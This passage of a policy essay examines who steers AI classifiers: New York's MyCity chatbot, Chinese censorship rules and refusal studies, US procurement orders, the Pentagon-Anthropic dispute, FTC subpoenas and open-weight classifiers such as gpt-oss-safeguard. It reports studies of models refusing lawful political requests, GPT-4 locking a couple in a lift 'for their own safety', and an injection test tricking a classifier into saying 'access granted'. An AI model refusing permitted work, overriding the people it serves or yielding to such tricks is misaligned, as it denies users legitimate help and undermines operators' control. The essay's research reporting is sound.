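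But the comptroller couldn't make the technology office change anything, and the office disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations, including one for structured testing of the chatbot. The city also treated the chatbot's answers as information rather than official decisions, which let it avoid several of the duties that make a government's authority acceptable. If the city refuses a business a licence, the owner can usually demand reasons and challenge them in court. The owner couldn't appeal an answer from the chatbot, because it had no legal effect.

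Renting the model weakened accountability further. Brennan (2024), of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, testified to the city council in *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects*. She pointed out that the city's master agreement with Microsoft was not in the public record, and that people can sue a government agency for violating their constitutional rights but generally can't sue its private supplier for that.

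Brennan told the council that Microsoft had refused to explain the training data when the city asked. The public disclosure is weaker evidence of a refusal because it contains only the phrase about proprietary data. That phrase may be standard language on a form, since the police department's entries for facial recognition and gunshot detection use the same words. Microsoft did decline to answer The Markup's questions about its role.

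Nothing suggests that Microsoft or OpenAI tilted the answers in its own favour, and neither had an obvious interest in whether restaurants take cash. The city's dependence on them mattered because it left the city unable to explain its own official answers. If the questions had been about what AI companies' agents may do, the supplier would have been interpreting rules about its own products. Britain would face that problem if GOV.UK Chat, which runs on an Anthropic model, started answering questions about AI agents' conduct.

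A government has some power over its supplier because it is a large customer, can change companies and can apply political pressure. It can also keep the most important parts of the system, such as the source pages, the test questions and the records of past answers, and rent only the weights. Britain's long pilots suggest that a capable public team can at least evaluate a model it doesn't own.

New York has begun to rebuild some of that ability. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that Mamdani announced a plan to hire technologists to build tools inside the government and reduce its reliance on vendors. The city council also passed a law in 2025 requiring an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the city's automated tools, take complaints from the public and arrange corrections. A tenant or a shop owner could then challenge an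 official system's answers there. The city budgeted $1.4 million for six staff and was supposed to open the office by June 2026, but in July there was still no sign of it.

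## Governments steering classifiers they do not own

New York City's government rented the model behind its MyCity chatbot and could not fully explain the chatbot's answers. A government can have far more influence over a model it neither owns nor rents. China's government decides which chatbots companies may offer to the public. The US government has set conditions on the models it buys, blacklisted a supplier over its rules, and opened a consumer-protection inquiry into AI companies. These models are general assistants, not public classifiers, but they also separate requests to answer from requests to refuse. Governments could use the same methods on the owner of a public classifier.

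### China's approval before release

In the summer of 2023 China issued its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes their requirements. Article 4 tells AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image, among other things. Under Article 17, a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it opens to the public. The CAC counted 238 services that completed this filing in 2024.

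"Core socialist values" is a standard in Hart's sense, and it is far too vague to train a model on. Technical documents turn it into something a company can test. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the current document from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. According to a compliance guide from Tech Jack Solutions, it lists 31 categories of risk and requires at least 2,000 test questions and a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries.

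A 2024 predecessor (translated into English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University) also had a bank of questions for testing refusals. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a second set on subjects such as China's political system and history. So a company couldn't pass by refusing to discuss politics at all. Officials set the categories and the pass marks, and the company had to work out which questions belonged in which set.

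The 2025 standard is formally a recommendation, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* questions whether its stricter measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry. Still, a company that needs the CAC to accept its filing has good reason to follow the state's recommendations. The CAC also checks models after release. Pan and Xu report that during a 2025 campaign, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their filters for politically sensitive content. The regulator therefore influenced the training data and the filters without holding any model weights.

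Companies also have reason to be stricter than the rules require. Suppose, for illustration, that answering a question the regulator objects to hurts a company 100 times as much as refusing a harmless one. The company then does best to refuse whenever it thinks the chance of an objection is above 1 in 101, or about 1%.

### How much Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that the government had censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

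The models differed less in accuracy. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

Regulation is one explanation for the refusals, and another is that decades of censorship have removed sensitive material from the Chinese web, so models trained on it learn less about these subjects. Pan and Xu tried to separate the two. If Chinese-language data were the main cause, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. Models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank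 on 30 less sensitive questions, so Chinese models aren't simply weaker or more cautious about everything.

The second test is less helpful against the training-data explanation than it looks, because censors also removed the sensitive subjects from the data. The refusals themselves may be better evidence. A model has to recognise a subject before it can decline to discuss it, and one that had never read about a dissident would probably guess or make something up. Pan and Xu also note that their version of ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the Measures took effect, but its academic origins could also explain that result. They conclude that their study can't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

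In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to judging conduct. They asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition, and changed only the city names and the word for the government from one request to the next.

| Share of requests refused, in English | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
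|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution cannot explain the gap, because the same model received otherwise identical requests. Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion (59.7% against 32.6%), and they refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censors, who seem to worry more about people organising than about criticism.

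However, the models were broader than those censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When the researchers asked the models to classify such requests instead, three of the four correctly labelled them non-mobilising 95% of the time. So the models could recognise the distinction but refused anyway, as a company might want if a missed violation would harm it much more than a needless refusal.

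In Chinese, explicit refusals depended much less on where the request was set, partly because the models often deflected instead, for instance by pointing users to official channels. These deflections, which an auditor counting only refusals would miss, made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

The table also gives a reason not to blame Chinese regulation for the whole gap. American models, which don't need the CAC's approval, were 23 percentage points more likely to refuse when the setting was China. If influences other than regulation have roughly the same effect on Chinese models, about 39 of those models' 62 points remain unexplained, and training data could account for some of those too. Liu and colleagues say their design cannot show whether regulation caused the difference. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues,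 2026) gives another reason for caution, since it compared how 19 models portrayed 3,991 political figures and found significant ideological differences even among American models.

A cleaner test would compare two versions of one model, built from the same data, where the company had prepared only one version for filing in China. Only companies could run that test.

Whatever the cause, the refusals can spread beyond China. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that the restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 model carry over to smaller models trained on its output. A foreign company that has had no contact with Chinese officials could build a classifier of agent conduct on one of these smaller models. The classifier might then block an agent from booking a hall for a lawful meeting in Shanghai but allow the same booking in Toronto.

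### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government buys a great deal of software, which gives it some influence over chatbots even though it has no general power to approve them before release. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, telling federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

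In December 2025, the White House budget office published guidance that requires vendors to supply an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user instructions and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, such as bias test results, but the guidance discourages them from demanding the model's weights. Most of this is disclosure, and much of it would help anyone checking a classifier.

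The main objection is that the buyer defines neutrality. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the suspect concepts. It names no dogma associated with the president's supporters. A federal manager might ask a model whether unconscious bias affects hiring. A fair summary of the research, including the studies that found an effect, would satisfy the first principle, but a hostile official could argue that it breaks the second.

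The order's defenders can reply that every customer decides what to buy, and that nobody has to sell to the government. They can also cite a failure in 2024, when Google's image generator changed the race of historical figures, apparently because its developers had overcorrected for bias. Requiring disclosure of such adjustments seems reasonable.

The order's reach depends on how companies respond. If a company keeps a separate version of its model for the government, the government's definition of neutrality affects only civil servants. If it changes its one model to keep the contract, the definition affects all its customers, most of whom won't know. A later president could also change the definition by replacing the order, without asking Congress.

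### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as a disagreement over contract terms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms came to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

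In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

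The next day, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In an earlier ruling, the same court had noted that the government had never before applied this label to a domestic company (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

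Hegseth's announcement was decentralised enforcement by command, because it would have required every defence contractor to refuse to deal with Anthropic, even on non-military work. If Anthropic had been running a public classifier, a bank with a military contract would have had to stop paying for it, whatever the bank thought of its verdicts.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, which is why two courts could reach opposite results.

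| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive (the majority's reading) |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
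| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that the sanctions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, that the government had denied the company a fair hearing, and that Hegseth had broken the procurement law. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The government had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Claude as essential. On 4 March, the day after the designation, the official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

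Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority held that the 2018 law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in the other law. The two courts did disagree about motive, as the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

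Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She also warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her prediction about incentives seems right, and it is the part of the case that matters most for classifiers. Under the majority's reading, a supplier's published rule against some use can itself count as the supply chain risk.

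The exclusion under the 2018 law was still in force in November 2026, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

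### Who should decide what the military may do with a model

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic authority. Congress makes the law, courts interpret it, and voters choose the president who commands the armed forces, but nobody elected Anthropic. If a supplier can forbid something that the law allows, it in effect adds to the law that governs the military. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department.

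Supplier control is also a practical problem, because no commander would want to depend on phoning a company for permission. A Pentagon official testified in writing that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the military would have to do this to make an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

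Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and a manufacturer is usually in a good position to know such limits. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. "All lawful uses" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. In practice the Pentagon's own lawyers decide first, so the clause would have replaced Anthropic's interpretation with theirs. Where a programme is secret, a court may never get the chance to overrule them.

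The two sides also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had. The government first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. By August it had largely dropped that claim, because Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't use models that stay "trapped in amber". That is a good point about any owner of weights, but the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new version before they use it, and Lin found nothing in the government's record explaining why those tests wouldn't be enough.

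The Pentagon has the better argument on the contract. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms should be free to buy elsewhere, and Lin agreed that it was. Amodei had offered to help with the handover. The argument from democratic authority supports the sanctions much less, since Congress had not authorised the Secretary to cut a company off from private customers for turning down a contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive.

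### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

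The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. This serves the public because customers need someone who can check a company's advertised claim that its classifier blocks dangerous actions. Invited evaluators such as METR see only what their agreements allow, whereas the FTC can compel a company to hand over records.

An inquiry can also change a model without any finding that the company broke the law. Anthropic said the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed. A company might make such changes early, hoping the agency will lose interest. The timing raises a suspicion of reprisal, since another part of the same administration was fighting Anthropic in court. But the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI, which had agreed to supply the Pentagon, and this is some evidence that the inquiry was not simply a reprisal.

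When the FTC settles a case, it normally publishes the proposed order and invites comments, so outsiders can read what the company has agreed to change. If the company instead quietly loosens or tightens its classifier and the agency closes the inquiry without a settlement, outsiders have no order to read.

### Telling public rules from hidden pressure

In lawful public rule-making, an official with legal authority publishes a general rule before the classifier's verdicts change, and the people it affects can challenge it before an independent reviewer. Unpublished pressure, such as a phone call or a hint about a contract, changes the verdicts without those steps.

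Publishing an order doesn't make it lawful. Millions of people could read the president's post about Anthropic, but an analysis on the legal website Lawfare found no apparent statutory basis for a government-wide ban, and Lin later set the ban aside. A government that publishes a rule can also still do most of its steering through private contacts. Anyone can read China's Measures, but a user refused by a chatbot can't see the company's question bank or what an inspector told the company about it.

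| Evidence | Suggests public rule-making | Suggests hidden pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Verdicts change after a law or rule text changes | Verdicts change while both stay the same |
| Scope | Every company and every similar case gets the same treatment | The change favours one official, party or supplier |
| Records | The company can name the legal demand it followed | Messages mention contracts, licences or inquiries but no legal duty |
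| Remedy | A court or other independent body can reverse the demand | The company can only comply or accept the penalty |

An outside body could collect the first two kinds of evidence by adapting the method of Liu and colleagues. It would run a fixed set of paired queries through the classifier every month. In one pair, a retailer's agent might receive a message about a supplier, sent by an official of the governing party in one version and by an opposition politician in the other. If the two verdicts began to differ in a month when no law or rule text had changed, investigators would know which month to look at first.

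Records of government pressure are harder to get. The public knows about the Pentagon's emails to Amodei because Anthropic sued, and a company that gives in has no reason to sue. A law could require classifier owners to log every request from an official to change a verdict, a rule or a training example, and to publish the log after a delay. The law would need exceptions for secret military work, and officials would be tempted to use them widely.

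A government can put pressure on a company without sending it any message, because the company can guess what the government wants. Grok similarly searched for Elon Musk's opinions though its prompt contained no instruction to do so. The paired queries would still detect the change in verdicts, but investigators might find no request behind it.

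## Open weights: gpt-oss-safeguard and community-run classifiers

A government can pressure a company that hosts a classifier, but it has much less control over copies that other people have already downloaded. On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that anyone can download, in two sizes (120b and 20b). According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a written policy and a piece of text, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone run the model, alter it or build it into a product.

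OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard for moderating online content. A gaming forum, for instance, could write a policy on posts about cheating. But a user can also give the model a description of an agent's action and rules for judging it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) comes close to this use, with the 20b version as the main classifier in a system meant to stop confidential data leaking through coding agents.

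### From a policy to a verdict

An older kind of classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy. It doesn't receive the policy itself, so changing a rule means labelling and training again. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the user edits the policy text instead. A retailer could add a clause on political pressure and get verdicts under it the same day.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to apply a policy using a method it first developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. It rewarded that tool for matching human experts' judgements. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, but not a set of expert judgements that outsiders could check or dispute.

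Users can read the model's reasoning, which most Claude Code users can't do. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy supplied. A supplier who obtained the reasoning behind a verdict therefore couldn't be sure it described the rule the model applied.

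### How accurate it is

OpenAI published three main results. In the first test, the model received several policies at once and got credit only if every label was right. The other two tests used F1, a score that falls with both missed violations and false alarms.

| Model | Every policy right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat, a public test (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
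| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column understate how accurate the models are on each policy. A model that got each of five policies right 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. The test was OpenAI's own, so the column mainly shows how closely each model's answers match OpenAI's reading of the policies. It also shows that OpenAI has a better classifier that it hasn't released.

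OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run on everything a platform carries. The technical report shows another problem, which matters more for agents. When a user's message tried to trick the model into saying "access granted" against its instructions, the 120b version resisted 72.8% of the time and the 20b version 51.2%, each worse than the model it was built from. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, for which it doesn't recommend the model, but a public classifier would also read messages from strangers with strong reasons to try such tricks.

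Rules with exceptions are harder to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations, each with policies at three levels of difficulty, and asked exactly which rules each conversation violated. The first level has standalone rules, the second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrites everything in an invented vocabulary.

| Exact set of violated rules found | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented vocabulary |
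|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

A policy that forbids giving in to officials unless a court has ruled against the supplier would belong at the second level. The task is harder than returning a single verdict because the average case contains about six violations. The last row is encouraging, but in that test the researchers had already identified which other rules affected each rule. The model therefore didn't have to decide which exceptions were relevant, which is a large part of interpreting a policy.

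Later open models have outscored gpt-oss-safeguard. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier from the AI company Reflection, also under Apache 2.0. On Reflection's own test, Iris reached an F1 of 88.8% on users' requests and 89.0% on chatbots' answers, while gpt-oss-safeguard scored at most 76.5% and 67.9%. The test favored Iris, because Reflection had trained it on the same policy that the test applied. Iris also has 14 fixed categories and must be retrained to apply a different rule, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard is unusual in not needing retraining.

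The general-purpose open models in the same test are a fairer comparison because, like gpt-oss-safeguard, they were given Reflection's policy as a prompt. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 88.5% and 80.3%, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 86.1% and 78.6%, using roughly two to five times as much compute. So a user who wants to supply the rule text can now do better with an ordinary open model, unless the user needs to keep false alarms rare. When each model could flag at most 5% of harmless requests, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 66.1% of the harmful ones, level with Qwen and well ahead of DeepSeek's 46.6%.

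*Jev-Guard* (2026) tests a model on agents' actions, which none of these tests covers. The model first picks the applicable policy from an editable tree, then judges the action under that policy. The paper reports that the model was 93.72% accurate on 7,033 cases and picked the right branch of the tree 93.10% of the time. An agent's operator might care about the branch as much as the verdict, since an action that a privacy policy forbids may be allowed under a security policy.

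### ROOST and what its community can decide

OpenAI prepared the release with Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit that helped identify what developers needed, tested the model and worked on its documentation. ROOST started in February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris. François's *Launching ROOST* put the nonprofit's initial funding at $28 million and named Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox as founding partners, alongside philanthropies such as the Knight Foundation and organisations linked to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Bluesky and Wikimedia joined as launch partners.

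François wrote that ROOST is "not a corporate membership organization", unlike MLCommons. But Roblox co-chairs its technical advisory committee, so companies still have a formal role. ROOST also stays out of the most contentious question, which is what the rules should be. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* noted that ROOST makes only tools and leaves platforms to write their own rules.

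The ROOST Model Community opened on the day of the release, and anyone can join for free. Members compare results, report problems and share policies. At a meeting described in ROOST's *Office Hours* (2026), someone presented a set of policy files written for gpt-oss-safeguard, with test examples for each, and invited others to translate, cut or extend them.

The community has less say over the model. ROOST's *Model Community* says that partner companies develop the models and release the weights, while ROOST looks after their user community. On the model's download page, OpenAI commits to "incorporating user feedback" in future releases, but OpenAI still decides what goes into them. If the community thought gpt-oss-safeguard read "pressure" too narrowly, it could ask OpenAI to change that or train its own copy.

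### What the licence hands over

The licence gives the user a good deal of control. The user writes the rule text, can keep it private or publish it, and chooses where the model runs, so no supplier has to see the queries. Nobody can change the model remotely, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's classifier, or switch it off. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls the model a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", which is true of the copies people already hold.

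The trainer still determines how the model interprets the words in a policy. Users can also change this, but only by retraining the model, which takes labelled examples, equipment and skill. Most users will have none of these, so they will keep the trainer's interpretation by default. The maker may end up choosing the rules too. *SingGuard* (2026), another model that accepts custom policies, comes with a built-in policy covering more than 80 types of risk, and many busy operators will presumably use it unchanged.

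### The same rules, read differently

How much this matters depends on how much models differ when given the same text. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five open models from three developers. It adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and asked each model whether replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

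On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85%. However, a single dissenting model is enough for a conversation to count, so even infrequent dissent by each model can produce high figures. If each model independently dissented in only 13% of cases, about half of all cases would contain a dissent. Many of the rules are also very vague, and a more specific rule, such as a ban on unlicensed suppliers, would almost certainly divide the models less.

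The models mostly leaned towards broad readings. He and colleagues also describe GPT-4 controlling a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot from letting a human come to harm. When told about a virus and a lockdown, GPT-4 shut a couple inside for their own safety.

Whoever writes the rule text can regain some control by specifying how to read it. He et al. took the five most disputed rules and told the models to follow one of 12 methods borrowed from legal interpretation, such as reading the words literally or following the rule's purpose. Across 5,000 conversations, giving no method produced the most disagreement, or nearly the most, on all five rules. But for some rules, only a few of the methods helped.

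A legal experiment shows more clearly what a model itself contributes to a decision, because the researchers changed the law and kept the rest of the case nearly fixed. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reused a test that other scholars had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger is badly hurt in a car accident, and the judge must decide whether to apply Kansas law, which caps damages, or Nebraska law, which doesn't. In Wyoming, a firm rule requires the court to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. A South Dakota court instead follows a standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment treats as the state where both people lived. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and which party deserved more sympathy, making eight versions. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times.

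The human judges followed the law 52% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed it 100% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50%.

GPT-4.1 followed the South Dakota standard every time and the Wyoming rule never, although its overall score looks like guessing. It always applied the law of the state where the people lived, whatever the text told it to do, so a legislature that replaced the standard with the rule would not have changed any of its verdicts. Someone who owned the rule text of a classifier built on GPT-4.1 would have had no control over this point, and could not have learned that from the overall score.

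The two best models agreed completely, so the problem may shrink as models improve. However, Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, since the legal materials allow a judge to depart from the parties' home state. If they are right, the human judges were divided on an open question, and both models resolved it the same way. A market that relied on either model would then get a very predictable rule that no lawmaker had chosen.

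An earlier study suggests that instructions can't always change how a model judges. In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-4o decided a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had also decided. Posner and Saran varied whether an earlier ruling favoured conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. When the earlier ruling favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40% of the judges did. Posner and Saran then tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o into deciding as the judges had. GPT-4o worked from summaries of the longest documents, which may have left out details that influenced the judges. Few people would want a classifier to be swayed by sympathy, but a community that did want some mercy in its verdicts might not be able to get it through instructions.

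### Wikipedia's edit classifier

Wikipedia's volunteers helped train their own classifier and so influenced how it judged. In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, introduced ORES, a service that scores edits to articles. It gives one probability that an edit is damaging and another that its author meant well. A well-meant edit can still be damaging, as when a newcomer breaks a table while trying to correct a date.

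*ORES: Lowering Barriers with Participatory Machine Learning in Wikipedia* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020) describes the system. Volunteers on each language's Wikipedia labelled a sample of past edits, about 20,000 in English. At a minute per edit, that would take about 330 hours. Where nobody had labelled edits, the Foundation offered a cruder model trained on which edits people had reversed.

ORES returns a probability, and the people using it decide how to act on it. Foundation staff tuned the thresholds in the site's own filters, which highlight edits likely to have problems, and the volunteers who write patrolling tools chose their own. Usually a person then reviews the edit and decides whether to undo it. On Spanish Wikipedia, however, a volunteer built a bot that undid edits automatically based on their ORES scores. Its operator stopped it after other editors complained that it was removing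 good work. The problem came from one person's choice of threshold and decision to act on a useful score without a human check, not from any change to the model's weights or labels.

Volunteers also found errors that the engineers had missed. Italian editors noticed that ORES rated edits as more suspicious if they contained the word "ha", which is laughter in English but means "has" in Italian. They could report the error because they saw the scores beside edits they understood, and the developers fixed it.

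The effect on newcomers was the main worry from the start. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues had found in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013) that Wikipedia's quality-control tools were helping to drive away well-meaning beginners, who were less likely to stay if someone reversed their first edits. The separate good-faith score was partly meant to address this by letting patrollers pick out people to help.

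The best evidence on ORES's own effect is more favourable than one might expect. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) compared edits scoring just above a filter's cut-off with those just below it. The two groups were nearly identical in quality, so any jump in reversals was probably due to the flag. Flagged edits were reversed more often, and the increase was larger for established editors than for those without an account or profile page. Patrollers had already been watching editors without an account or profile page closely, and the flags drew attention to everyone else. But the study measured reversals and didn't show whether more newcomers stayed.

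Wikimedia has since moved its models to a new system called Lift Wing and replaced the ORES edit scores with "revert risk" models. *Fair Multilingual Vandalism Detection System for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) presents one trained on 47 languages and finds it more accurate than ORES and less biased against some groups of contributors. The model learns from past reversals, which saves volunteers the labelling. But its standard for a bad edit now comes from whoever reverses the most edits, rather than from a panel asked to judge damage. Administrators on each Wikipedia can choose whether to use the scores for automatic reversals, and how cautious to be.

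### Bluesky's independent labellers

Since March 2024, the social network Bluesky has let anyone run a service that attaches labels such as "spoiler" or "screenshot" to posts and accounts. Users choose which services to subscribe to and whether each label hides a post, adds a warning or does nothing.

*Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues, 2024) counted about sixty announced services in the first months, many of which had never issued a label. A few automated services produced most of the independent labels. The numbers will have changed since, and the number of labels a service issues is a poor measure of how many people subscribe to it. The largest concentration is in any case part of the design, because everyone who uses Bluesky's own app gets the company's moderation labels and can't avoid them without switching to a different app.

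Competing labels do little harm on Bluesky, because if one user hides a post and another doesn't, both get what they wanted. They wouldn't work on Wikipedia, where everyone reads the same article and each edit must be either kept or reverted. Labels for trading agents fall between these cases. One shop can refuse an agent while another serves it, but refusals deter misconduct only if enough shops refuse for the same reason.

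### Forks and a single answer

With open weights, anyone who thinks a classifier has been captured can fork it, and no owner can stop them. The main difficulty is that if everyone forks, decentralised enforcement may lose the single shared answer it relies on.

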